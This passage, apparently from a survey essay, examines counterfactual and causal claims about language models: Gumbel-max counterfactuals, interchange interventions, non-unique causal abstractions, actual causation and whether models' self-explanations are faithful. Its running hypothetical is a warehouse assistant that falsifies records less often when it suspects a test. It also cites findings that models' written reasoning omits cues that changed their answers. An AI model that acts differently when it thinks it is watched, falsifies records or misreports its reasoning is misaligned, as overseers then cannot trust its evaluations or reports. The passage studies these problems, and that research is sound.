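
The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each option j a score made up of the logarithm of its probability and a random amount $g_j$, and picks the option with the highest score:

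$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_j\,(\log p_j + g_j), \qquad g_j = -\log(-\log u_j),$$

where each $u_j$ is a separate random number between 0 and 1. The random amounts follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and with this distribution each option wins with exactly its own probability. To answer a counterfactual question, we keep every $g_j$ and change only the probabilities. If a choice between A and B came out as A when the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, it still comes out as A when they become 0.7 and 0.3.

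When there are only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, which means that a change making an outcome more likely on average never prevents it in any particular case. If we apply it directly to whether the assistant behaves well or badly, the answer is 0.375, but this is a substantial assumption. The imaginary drug in the example by Bareinboim and colleagues violates monotonicity, because it does harm on average but would have saved a few of the patients who died without it. The assistant might violate it too. Believing that the food is real could make the assistant more willing to help the manager when its reasoning happens to start with the manager's deadline, and less willing when it starts with the customers.

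Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot test the assumption. Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal later found other models that satisfy stability, which may give different counterfactuals, and cases where stability allows results it was meant to exclude. Ravfogel and colleagues offer a partial defence of the Gumbel-max model. If three or more options each have independent noise from the same distribution added to their scores, and the option with the highest total is chosen, then only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. Psychologists and economists have long modelled human choices this way, but Ravfogel and colleagues say their own reason for assuming this setup is mainly precedent.

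The model can be useful for finding cases that deserve a closer look, even if its assumption is debatable. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and evaluated a new treatment policy that standard methods wrongly rated as better than the doctors' policy. They used counterfactuals to pick out patients who had died but would supposedly have lived under the new policy. One such patient's record showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

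### Applying it to text

Chatzi and colleagues apply the Gumbel-max model to a language model's choice of each token. They save the state of the random number generator at every token, change a word, and reuse the same noise for the rest. In a test on 2,000 questions with two small models, text regenerated with the same noise stayed closer to the original than text regenerated with fresh noise. They expected this from stability, but it doesn't show that the model would really have written the closer text.

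Often nobody has saved the noise, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from the text. At each position, they draw a score for the token that occurred and lower scores for all the others, which gives noise that would have produced the recorded text. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the method yields a range of possible counterfactual texts. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies a similar method to student writing, using a language model in place of the process that produced the essays. It also uses the recovered noise as an adjustable control over how closely new text resembles the original. That is sensible, but the user then chooses how closely the two texts are linked.

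Applying the model to tokens creates a further problem, because stability for each token doesn't guarantee it for conduct. Suppose the assistant's reasoning ends with a question to itself, and a single "Yes" or "No" settles what it does. In the recorded conversation it suspected a test, the question was "Should I change the readings?", and it answered "No", which had probability 0.8. Under the alternative belief it misbehaves with probability 0.5. If we keep the Gumbel noise, the result depends on how the new reasoning ends:

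- If the same question appears at the same position, "Yes" still means misconduct, and the chance is 0.375.
- If the new reasoning is one token longer, the answer uses the noise for a different position, and the chance is 0.5.
- If the question at that position is "Should I refuse?", "No" now means misconduct. The noise that favoured "No" before still favours it, and the chance is 0.625.

So the Gumbel-max model can produce all three answers for the same pair of rates. The differences come from wording and length, which have little to do with whether the assistant is willing to falsify records.

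### Does the real sampler settle it?

A laboratory that runs its own model can replay a conversation under the new belief, using the same sampling program and the same seed, the starting number from which the program calculates all its random numbers. Chatzi and colleagues point out that reusing the seed is not enough if part of the original output becomes part of the input, because the first random number would then go to a later token than before. Saving the random number generator's state at each token solves this.

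An example from Sidney Morgenbesser supports holding the sampler's random numbers fixed. You decline a bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. It seems obvious that you would have won if you had bet. We hold the result of the toss fixed because your bet would not have affected it, and the assistant's belief doesn't affect the random numbers either. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases.

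With a seed, a fixed calculation produces the next random number, so there is also a fact about what that number would have been. This would be in doubt if the numbers came from an unpredictable physical process, because philosophers disagree about whether there is any fact about how an unflipped coin would have landed. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, discuss the principle that there is, known as conditional excluded middle. Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, notes that the principle seems indispensable to the potential outcomes framework, a standard approach to causal inference.

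But a random number only picks a word through a rule for turning numbers into words, and many rules give the same probabilities. If the program lays out its tokens along a line, their order comes from the arbitrary numbering of the vocabulary. Renumbering the tokens would leave every probability unchanged, but, as in the example with four outcomes, it could change the counterfactual from "would have warned the inspector" to "would have falsified the records". Morgenbesser's case involves no such rule, because the toss itself gives the result, whatever you bet.

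The seed and the program therefore determine only what this software would have printed in this conversation, which an accident investigator might want to know. The result is little evidence of the assistant's tendency to falsify records, since another laboratory could run the same network with a different sampler, find the same rates of falsification, and get the opposite result for this conversation.

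### Which claims survive

The rate of misconduct under a stated belief is still well defined, provided that the researcher also states how the belief changes and what happens to the prompt and the reasoning. The assistant misbehaves 20% of the time under one belief and 50% under the other, a difference of 30 percentage points however we link the draws. We can also still say of the recorded conversation that, before the sampler drew the first token, the chance of misconduct would have been 0.5 if the assistant had believed that the use was real. This claim ignores the fact that the assistant then behaved well. If we take that into account, the chance can again be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.625, depending on how we link the draws.

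Some claims that sound like rates have no single value unless the link is specified. In the table of 100 conversations, the belief changes the assistant's conduct in 30, 50 or 70 of them, depending on the link. A researcher who doesn't know the link can say that the belief changes conduct in at least 30, but not exactly how many. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports a similar problem with rankings based on people's side-by-side judgments of language models' answers. Letting the models share random draws can change the ranking of three or more models, even with an unlimited number of answers.

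This example supports neither "it would have falsified the records" nor "it would still have refused". Such claims about a single case are better supported when the rate of misbehaviour under the alternative belief is close to 0 or 1. If the assistant misbehaved 98% of the time when it believed that the use was real, the chance that it would have misbehaved in the recorded conversation with that belief would be at least 0.975 under any link. If the rate were 1%, the chance would be at most 0.0125. A laboratory can also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but it is then studying an assistant that runs differently from the one in the record.

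Claims about one forward pass, a single run of the network over a given text, are even safer because they involve no sampling. Joshi and colleagues discuss a model that complied with a harmful request and ask what change to its activations would have made it refuse. A laboratory can compute the network's next-token probabilities for any specified edit.

Counterfactual claims about long tasks are harder to assess because each step can be likely even when the whole sequence is unlikely. On Hannes Leitgeb's account, a counterfactual is true if the chance of the outcome is high enough. Suppose "high enough" means at least 0.9, and an agent with a different belief would have taken each of 20 independent steps with probability 0.95. Then "it would have taken this step" is true of every step, but the chance that it would have taken all 20 is only 36%. Hájek avoids this mismatch by requiring a chance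 of 1, but by that standard almost no claim about what a model would have written is true when a sampler picks its words.

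## Finding a causal variable inside a neural network, and why the result is not unique

Before researchers can edit activations to lower a network's confidence that it is being tested, they have to find the activations that represent that confidence. They usually write down a simple causal model of the computation and search the network for activations that behave like the model's variables. If the effects of interventions on the simple model match those of the corresponding interventions on the network, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. But one network often has many causal abstractions, and they can give conflicting accounts of what it computes.

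### Swapping activations between two runs

In 2022 the Stanford AI Lab explained the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The network always gets the total right, and the question is how. One hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, and then adds z to the result. Testing this takes five steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a structural causal model, with S = x + y and total = S + z.
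2. Choose an alignment map, which says which activations hold S. The simplest kind picks out one neuron.
3. Run the model and the network on a "base" input, (1, 3, 5), and a "source" input, (4, 5, 6). The totals are 9 and 15, and S is 4 and 9.
4. Carry out an interchange intervention: run the base input again, but with S taken from the source. The simple model gives 9 + 5 = 14. In the network, copy the chosen neuron's activation from the source run into the base run and let the later layers continue from there.
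5. Compare the results. If the network also outputs 14, it agrees with the model on this pair of inputs.

Repeating steps 3 to 5 on many pairs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the two agree. For N pairs of base inputs $b_i$ and source inputs $s_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network}(b_i, s_i) = \text{model}(b_i, s_i)\big],$$

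where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs after the swap are equal and 0 if they are not. A network can get every total right and still score badly. In that case either the hypothesis or the guess about where S is stored is wrong.

A variable seldom has neurons to itself, so the alignment map usually changes coordinates first. Let φ be an invertible function that turns a layer's activations h into new coordinates, some of which the researcher assigns to S. The activations after a swap are

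$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_b) \text{ with the coordinates for } S \text{ taken from } \phi(h_s)\big).$$

Researchers can learn φ instead of guessing it. In distributed alignment search, they choose how many coordinates S gets and then train φ until the swaps produce the outputs that the simple model predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a case where this worked. The network is given two pairs of objects and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. No group of neurons played the causal role of the variable "the first pair matches", but rotating the coordinates of one layer was enough to find it.

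### One network, two algorithms

The same total also comes from adding y and z first. The two algorithms have different intermediate variables, and they predict different results for the swap:

| | (x + y) + z | x + (y + z) |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate variable | x + y | y + z |
| Its value on the base input (1, 3, 5) | 4 | 8 |
| Its value on the source input (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 11 |
| Total on the base input after the swap | 9 + 5 = 14 | 1 + 11 = 12 |

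An experiment may not be able to decide between them. For example, a network's hidden layer might just copy x, y and z into three neurons, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and its output neuron might add all three at once.

The test of the first algorithm uses the coordinates $h_1 + h_2$, $h_2 - h_1$ and $h_3$, which are 4, 2 and 5 on the base input. Taking the first from the source gives 9, 2 and 5, which corresponds to activations of 3.5, 5.5 and 5. These add up to 14, as predicted. The test of the second algorithm uses $h_1$, $h_2 + h_3$ and $h_3 - h_2$. Taking $h_2 + h_3$ from the source gives activations of 1, 4.5 and 6.5, which add up to 12, also as predicted. Both predictions hold for every pair of inputs, so both algorithms score 100%, and each map is only a rotation with a change of scale. The network is most naturally described as computing neither x + y nor y + z, but the two scores don't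 show this.

Even for one algorithm, the map is not unique. The second coordinate could be $h_2$ itself instead of $h_2 - h_1$. Raising the sum to 9 while $h_2$ stays at 3 gives activations of 6, 3 and 5, and the total is again 14. If the network had another output for the larger of x and y, that output after the swap would be 5.5 under the original map and 6 under the new one. Both maps give the same value of x + y on every input, but they hold different things fixed when x + y changes. Researchers face the same choice when they pick between equivalent redescriptions of an assistant's suspicion, but here the choice is part of the alignment map and easy to miss.

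### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the standard tests. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Méloux and colleagues list 56 formulas for computing XOR in networks of about the same depth as their example.

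Their network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for an exhaustive search. They searched from both ends:

- Starting from the network, they tried every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. There were 85. They then looked for logic gates that fitted the activations of each neuron in a circuit, and found 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.
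- Starting from algorithms, they took only two candidates and searched for groups of neurons that gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 such mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

These numbers exclude trivial variants, such as those made by swapping the labels 0 and 1. The search that started from the network also did not cover gates spread over several neurons, so it missed some interpretations.

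As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Some of this variety may reflect real redundancy in the network. If a network contains two routes that can each compute XOR, then finding both circuits is correct and doesn't indicate ambiguity. But redundancy can't explain why a single circuit has hundreds of interpretations, because those interpretations assign different logic gates to the same neurons.

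XOR may also be too easy a test, because a network with spare capacity can do one small task in many ways, whereas a language model has to use the same activations for thousands of tasks. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this when they trained networks on several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling significantly after four gates. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. Nobody can enumerate the explanations of a language model, so we don't know whether the number shrinks or grows at that scale.

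### Any network, any algorithm

Alignment maps for language models can be much more flexible than a choice of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if a map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
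- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers the interventions researchers normally use, whose values come from actual inputs. Most of its conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that a newly initialised transformer, the standard design for language models, almost certainly produces different activations for different inputs if it computes with exact numbers. The condition on outputs can fail in theory, because a layer may be too narrow for every word in a large vocabulary to be a possible top prediction, but language models seem to meet it in practice.

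The case of one variable V at one layer shows roughly why the conditions are enough. Each input produces a different pattern of activations, so a map can assign to each pattern the value of V that the algorithm would compute for that input, and store a label for the input in the remaining coordinates. An interchange intervention combines the source's value of V with the base's label. If base and source differ in V, no ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any activations, including ones that make the network output what the algorithm predicts. If they don't differ in V, the swap changes nothing, and the network already gives the right answer because it solves the task. Such a map is a giant look-up table that contains most of the "algorithm".

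Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible maps on real networks. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. They tested the algorithm on open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

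With flexible maps, accuracy was 100% on models of every size with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, so the experiment goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage of training. A linear map, which only rotates the coordinates, scored well only as the model improved. But even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that the map may have partly learned the task itself.

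### States the network never produces

Interchange interventions may combine inserted and original values in ways that never occur in a real run, even though they are supposed to be safe because every inserted value comes from one. For example, if the adding network only receives whole numbers, its hidden layer never contains 3.5, 5.5 and 5 together without an intervention.

Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about this. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that changing part of a layer's activation space can switch on dormant pathways, which the network does not ordinarily use. The intervention then has the predicted effect, but the explanation misrepresents how the network works. This is now called an interpretability illusion.

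A toy network shows how it can happen. Let Y be an assistant's leaning towards refusal, with

$$Y = r + 2w.$$

The activations r and u are both 1 when the assistant suspects a test and 0 when it doesn't. Suspicion affects refusal only through r, because no later layer uses u and w is always 0 in ordinary runs. A researcher who overlooks r rotates u and w into the coordinates u + w and w − u, and proposes that u + w is the assistant's suspicion. To test this, the researcher starts with a base conversation with suspicion, where u = 1 and w = 0, and copies in u + w = 0 from a conversation without it. Since w − u stays at −1, the swap gives u = 0.5 and w = −0.5, and Y falls from 1 to 1 − 1 = 0. The opposite swap sets both u and w to 0.5, and Y rises from 0 to 1. Both results match what the proposal predicts, so its accuracy is 100%.

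The coordinate u + w perfectly tracks suspicion and perfectly controls refusal, but the assistant never uses it. The swap changes refusal only because it pushes w to values that w never otherwise has.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had used such interventions, replied in 2024, arguing in part that the explanation still predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once everyone says what the explanation is for. That seems partly right, since someone who only wants to control refusals can use u + w. But suppose r also determines whether the assistant warns customers about spoiled food. Someone who asks what the assistant would have done without its suspicion also needs to know about the warnings, which changing u + w does not affect.

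One remedy is to disturb the activations that the explanation leaves out. If u + w were the only route from suspicion to refusal, changing r would not affect Y, but it does. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into a new measure, the causal abstraction error, and compares it with more than 30 others. In six experiments, each with a planted mistake, interchange intervention accuracy detected two of the mistakes and the new measure detected all six.

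The check can itself push a system into states it otherwise never reaches, because it disturbs the parts that the explanation leaves out. In the experiment that involved unreachable states, this made a correct explanation look worse and harder to tell apart from the faulty one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that people can still make a map complicated enough to pass the new measure. The measure also doesn't distinguish x + y from y + z in the adding network, because under both maps the coordinate that the explanation leaves out has no effect on the total.

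### Restricting the map

The obvious response to Sutter's theorem is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. A search limited to these maps can at least fail to find a variable. In the network that compares pairs of objects, the intermediate variables could be found fairly well with linear maps in the early layers but much less well in the third, which seems to show where the network uses them. With flexible maps, this difference between layers disappeared.

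There is also reason to expect linear maps to find what the network uses, because if a linear function can read a variable off one layer, the next layer can easily do the same. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that has a non-linear representation, although there are examples in smaller networks. One small network that repeats sequences of symbols stores each symbol's position in the size of a vector and the symbol's identity in the vector's direction. Sutter and colleagues interpret the evidence differently and think some features in language models probably are non-linear. If so, a linear map would miss them, and a more flexible map might appear to find features that the network does not have. This is the dilemma in their paper's title, and they know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Researchers who use probes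 argued about the same question for years without settling it.

Preferring simple maps doesn't make the answer unique, even if it helps rule out look-up tables. Both maps for the adding network are linear. The 159 mappings in the XOR network use groups of neurons without any rotation, and choosing the explanation with the fewest parts still left more than one.

### Comparing with random networks

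In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem, and propose a test. Apply the method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and compute

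$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

They tried this with probes on BERT, an early language model from Google, and 20 random copies of it. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

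Méloux and colleagues did not try the test on interchange interventions. If it were applied to Sutter's flexible maps, p would be 1 and the explanation would fail, because random models also score 100%. That result would correctly count against the method, but we would learn little about the network from it. Maps this flexible can score 100% on anything, so the test would reject the explanation even when the proposed algorithm is correct.

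Linear maps would probably do better, since they scored well only on trained models. But passing shows only that training produced something that fits the proposed algorithm. Méloux and colleagues themselves call the comparison "a very low bar". For example, a network trained to add x, y and z wouldn't add if its weights were random, so x + y and y + z would both pass as intermediate variables.

### Assumptions that single out one answer

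Statisticians usually make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable by adding a stronger assumption. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) assume that neurons affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors. They also assume that every factor has "anchors": at least one neuron that feeds into that factor and no other, and at least one neuron that receives input from that factor alone. An anchor's connections then match those of its factor, so a researcher can identify the factors from the graph of which neurons affect which, without proposing an algorithm beforehand. Under these assumptions and standard conditions such as faithfulness, the factors and their connections are unique except for how the factors are numbered.

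None of the copying network's neurons depends on x + y alone or on y + z alone, so neither sum can have the anchors that the assumption requires. Neither sum therefore counts as a variable of the network, a conclusion that could not be reached from interchange intervention accuracy.

Saulus and colleagues tried the method on small networks that classify numbers below a million by whether they are divisible by 6. They expected to find factors for divisibility by 2 and by 3. One factor matched divisibility by 2, with an average correlation of 0.80. A looser measure of dependence gave 0.55 for divisibility by 6, 0.32 for divisibility by 3, and at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7. The low score for divisibility by 3 might mean that the method missed that variable or that the networks compute the answer another way. In simulated systems that met the method's assumptions,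 the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when theory allowed recovery up to a change of scale.

The theorem gives uniqueness, but the method only approximates it and must be given the number of factors in advance. It is not known whether large language models have anchors, though Saulus and colleagues think it plausible that a few neurons serve a single concept even if most serve many. Faithfulness is also a doubtful assumption for a network, because variables that determine one another exactly can easily violate it.

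Even in the ideal case, the theorem determines a factor's values only up to a relabelling, or up to a change of scale and zero point if each factor is a linear function of the neurons that feed into it. A laboratory could therefore learn which factor is the assistant's suspicion without learning which of its values corresponds to a confidence of 0.1.

A laboratory that trains its own network can instead build the variable in. The Stanford AI Lab describes training a network to give the right answer after swaps at a chosen place, so that, for example, a particular neuron comes to hold x + y. This guarantees one good map but doesn't rule out others. It also produces a different network, so it doesn't help analyse a conversation that an existing model has already had.

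### Cheap implementation, costly explanation

Geiger and colleagues, who helped to develop the method, accept Sutter's theorem but don't think it refutes causal abstraction. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a similar problem, arguing that if the theory of what it takes to run a program is loose enough, physical systems count as running programs far too easily. Geiger and colleagues reply that running an algorithm, in a minimal sense, really is that easy. In this sense, a network runs an algorithm if, for every intervention on the algorithm, some operation on the network has the matching effect. The theorem guarantees that such operations exist, but a good explanation is harder to find.

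They illustrate the difference with the task about two pairs of objects. A circuit could record whether the first pair matches and then compute the final answer directly from all four objects. The record and the final answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so under a suitable map the circuit implements the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results. But changing "the first pair matches" requires both overwriting the record and replacing the rule that computes the final answer. Most people would say that the circuit doesn't really use the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about explanation, because we explain behaviour partly to predict what the system will do next.

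An alignment map should work on inputs that were not used to train it, because an explanation that holds only for the examples used to find it doesn't let us predict what happens with new ones. Suppose a child does the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she checks each pair and compares. We then expect her to do it with arrows too, once she can tell up from down.

Sutter's results support this test. The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from training. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that contrived maps are hard to learn, which would be a second safeguard. In Sutter's results, they were hard to learn for only one algorithm, which copies its first input and scored about 50% with every kind of map. For the other algorithms, flexible maps scored close to 100%.

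A test needs more new inputs when failures are rarer. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues found that the number of interventions needed to catch a wrong explanation is inversely proportional to the share of inputs on which it fails. Catching an explanation that fails on 1% of inputs takes a few hundred interventions. The new inputs also have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters, as the new names did but the new sentences did not.

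Testing whether an explanation generalises to new inputs is the best of these remedies against look-up tables, but it helps less when two explanations fit equally well. Both explanations of the adding network hold for any three numbers, so new inputs can't distinguish them. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the only new inputs to test are slightly noisy versions of those four.

### Is uniqueness necessary?

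It may not matter that a network has several equally good explanations. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms, which posit different underlying quantities but give the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues mention this as a case where scientists accept more than one theory. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good if it supports prediction and control, even if another does so equally well. The two accounts of the adding network fit this view, since one correctly predicts the effect of changing x + y and the other correctly predicts the effect of changing y + z.

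The pragmatic view works as long as the rival maps give the same answer in the case in question. Under both maps for x + y, the total would have been 14 if x + y had been 9. That claim is well defined as far as these maps go, even though neither map is the correct one. But the larger of the first two numbers would have been 5.5 under one map and 6 under the other.

A counterfactual claim therefore requires only that the admissible maps agree, even if there are several, as in Rubenstein's condition for coarse variables. This makes the restrictions useful even though none of them leaves a single map. Without them, look-up tables are admissible, and they can be built to give almost any outcome for a swap. Simplicity, generalisation and the check on left-out activations exclude maps that we have no good reason to think describe the network, and the remaining maps may agree.

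### A variable for belief

Suppose a laboratory announces that it has found the warehouse assistant's belief that it is being tested. The laboratory has trained a linear map that computes a confidence T from the activations in one layer. When researchers swap T between conversations, what the assistant does with the records changes exactly as a simple model predicts. This is better evidence than a probe could give, because a probe only shows what information the activations contain, not whether that information affects what the assistant does.

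Choosing a map still means choosing what else to hold fixed. In the earlier example with three confidences, one linear map could use the coordinates T and F (test and fiction), and another could use T and U (test and unreal). Both maps give the same T for every conversation, and each matches its own simple model perfectly. But lowering T to 0.1 gives misconduct of 0.2 with one map and 0.7 with the other.

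An interchange intervention also requires choosing a source conversation. To set T to 0.1, the laboratory has to copy the activations that encode T from a conversation in which the assistant's confidence was 0.1. Any such conversation will work if T occupies a single coordinate, but if T occupies several, two conversations with the same T can supply different activations, and the assistant may respond differently to each.

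A variable also needs more than a causal role to count as a belief. Geiger and colleagues adopt three criteria for saying that part of a system represents something: the part carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the representation can be wrong. The first two resemble Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions of accuracy and use. The third is harder to reconcile with the search for high scores. Suppose the assistant takes a real order from a careless company for a test. A simple model, in which T stands for "this is a test", treats this as a mistake. A more complicated model, in which T stands for "this is a test, or a real order that looks badly made", could fit the assistant better, but it would not count this as a mistake. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we may have to prefer a simpler abstraction to a more exact one if we want to speak of misrepresentation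 at all. So a laboratory that keeps adjusting its map and model until the score is perfect may end up with a variable that predicts the assistant well but is no longer its belief about tests.

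## Claims that a piece of information or a component made the difference

Researchers often explain what a model did by pointing to one thing, such as a sentence in the prompt or a group of neurons. The usual check is to remove that thing and see whether the behaviour changes. Lawyers use the same test, called the but-for test, when they say an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The test fails when two things were present and either alone would have been enough to produce the behaviour.

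### Two cues, either of which is enough

Suppose the warehouse assistant refuses to falsify records whenever it sees at least one sign of a test. Cue A is the company's name, Example Foods. Cue B is the manager's email address, which ends in "testlab". With 1 for present and 0 for absent, its refusal R is

$$R = \max(A, B).$$

Both cues are present, and the assistant refuses to falsify the records. If the laboratory changes only the name or only the address, the assistant still refuses because the remaining cue is enough. By the but-for test, neither cue made a difference. But if the laboratory changes both, the assistant falsifies the records.

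A colleague describes the same prompt with one variable, S, for "some cue is present". In this description, R = S, and setting S to 0 turns the refusal into falsification, so the presence of a cue did make a difference. Setting S to 0 is also unambiguous, because the only way to do it is to remove both cues.

### Actual causation

Philosophers use the term "actual causation" for what caused what in a particular case. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, explain a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that was designed to handle redundancy. In the 2005 version, an event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

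1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some contingency, meaning a setting of other variables, under which the outcome would disappear if the event did. The event must also be enough to keep the outcome in place under that contingency, even if variables on the path between them stay at their actual values.
3. The event includes nothing superfluous.

Cue A passes because, when B is set to 0, the assistant refuses if A is 1 and falsifies the records if A is 0. Cue B passes for the same reason, with the roles of A and B swapped. The combination "cue A and a polite greeting" fails the third condition because cue A passes without the greeting.

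Halpern later proposed a stricter version in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which only lets a contingency hold variables at their actual values. B was actually 1, so we can no longer set it to 0 to show the effect of A. The cause is now A and B together, and each cue is only part of it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies this version to a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist would each have started alone. It gives each a responsibility of 1/2, 1 divided by the number of events in the joint cause. By the same formula, each of ten sufficient cues would have a responsibility of 1/10.

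*What caused what?* (2017) objects that the stricter version gets the logic backwards. If the assistant refuses only when it sees both cues, the stricter version counts each cue as a cause by itself, although neither is enough to produce the refusal. If either cue is enough, it counts only the pair as a cause. Halpern reasons that a cause is what would have to change for the outcome to change. Removing one cue prevents the refusal when the assistant needs both, but both must be removed when either is enough. This use of "cause" seems reasonable, but so does the older one, and everyone agrees on what the assistant does in each of the four combinations of cues.

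### Why the verdict depends on the model

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. A model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering has the same equation as the two cues, so by the 2005 definition both throws are causes. Halpern and Pearl add two variables, for whether each rock hits the intact bottle:

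$$\text{Suzy hits} = \text{Suzy throws}, \qquad \text{Billy hits} = \min(\text{Billy throws},\, 1 - \text{Suzy hits}).$$

The bottle shatters if either rock hits it. Suzy's throw is still a cause and Billy's is not, which philosophers call preemption. Billy's throw would count as a cause only if, in the contingency where Suzy doesn't throw, it were enough to shatter the bottle even with "Billy hits" held at its actual value of 0. It isn't enough, because a rock that doesn't hit the bottle can't break it.

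The assistant might work like this too. Perhaps it reads the company's name and concludes that it is in a test without considering the address. In that case the name alone caused the refusal, but a causal model can represent this only if it has a variable for which cue triggered the conclusion. A remark about the name in the chain of thought is weak evidence for the value of this variable, because language models sometimes seem to settle on an answer before they mention a test.

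Halpern and Hitchcock hold that once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations, but that the choice itself is partly subjective. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, add that it depends on what the model is for. Some choices are still better than others, and Halpern and Hitchcock give several guidelines:

- A model should have enough variables that adding more no longer changes the verdict. Splitting one causal path into smaller steps is usually harmless, whereas adding a new path, as in the bottle example, can reverse the result.
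- A variable needs enough values to capture its effects. If only a hard push opens a stuck door but any push sets off the alarm, "pushed hard or not" can't explain the alarm.
- Variables should not be logically related. Martha can't say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", so a model shouldn't treat these as two separate events.

The last guideline means that S ("some cue is present") can replace A and B but can't be used alongside them, since nobody can set A to 1 and S to 0 together. The guideline doesn't favour either description. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) defends the definition as resilient but warns that people can abuse the freedom to choose variables.

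Equations alone do not settle whether a component was a cause either. Suppose a company runs a safety filter on every request, and someone sends a harmless one. The answer will be safe if the request is harmless or the filter works, which is the same equation as for the two cues. By the 2005 definition, the filter is a cause of the safe answer, because the answer would have depended on it if the request had been harmful. Most people would disagree, as they do in Halpern and Hitchcock's example, where a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned.

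Halpern and Hitchcock's solution is to rank situations by how normal they are and ignore those less normal than what actually happened. If harmful requests are rare, the filter is no longer a cause. But "normal" can refer to frequency, moral rules, an institution's policies or how a device is supposed to work. When testers attack the system, harmful requests are normal and the filter may count as a cause again. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeller could choose a ranking that rules out any unwelcome cause.

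### When a model explains its own answer

A model that explains its answer makes a causal claim about itself. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models' written reasoning often omits cues that changed their answers, such as examples in which the correct option was always A. That year Yanda Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could use a model's explanation to predict its answers to altered questions.

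Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, applied the but-for test to what models tell users in their final answers. A user asks a trivia question and suggests an answer. The model replies and adds a line naming any supplied information that its answer relied on. The researchers then put the question to the model four more times without the suggestion, and label the suggestion by these counterfactual answers:

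- It is influential if the model gave the suggested answer, but gives it at most once in the four tries without the suggestion.
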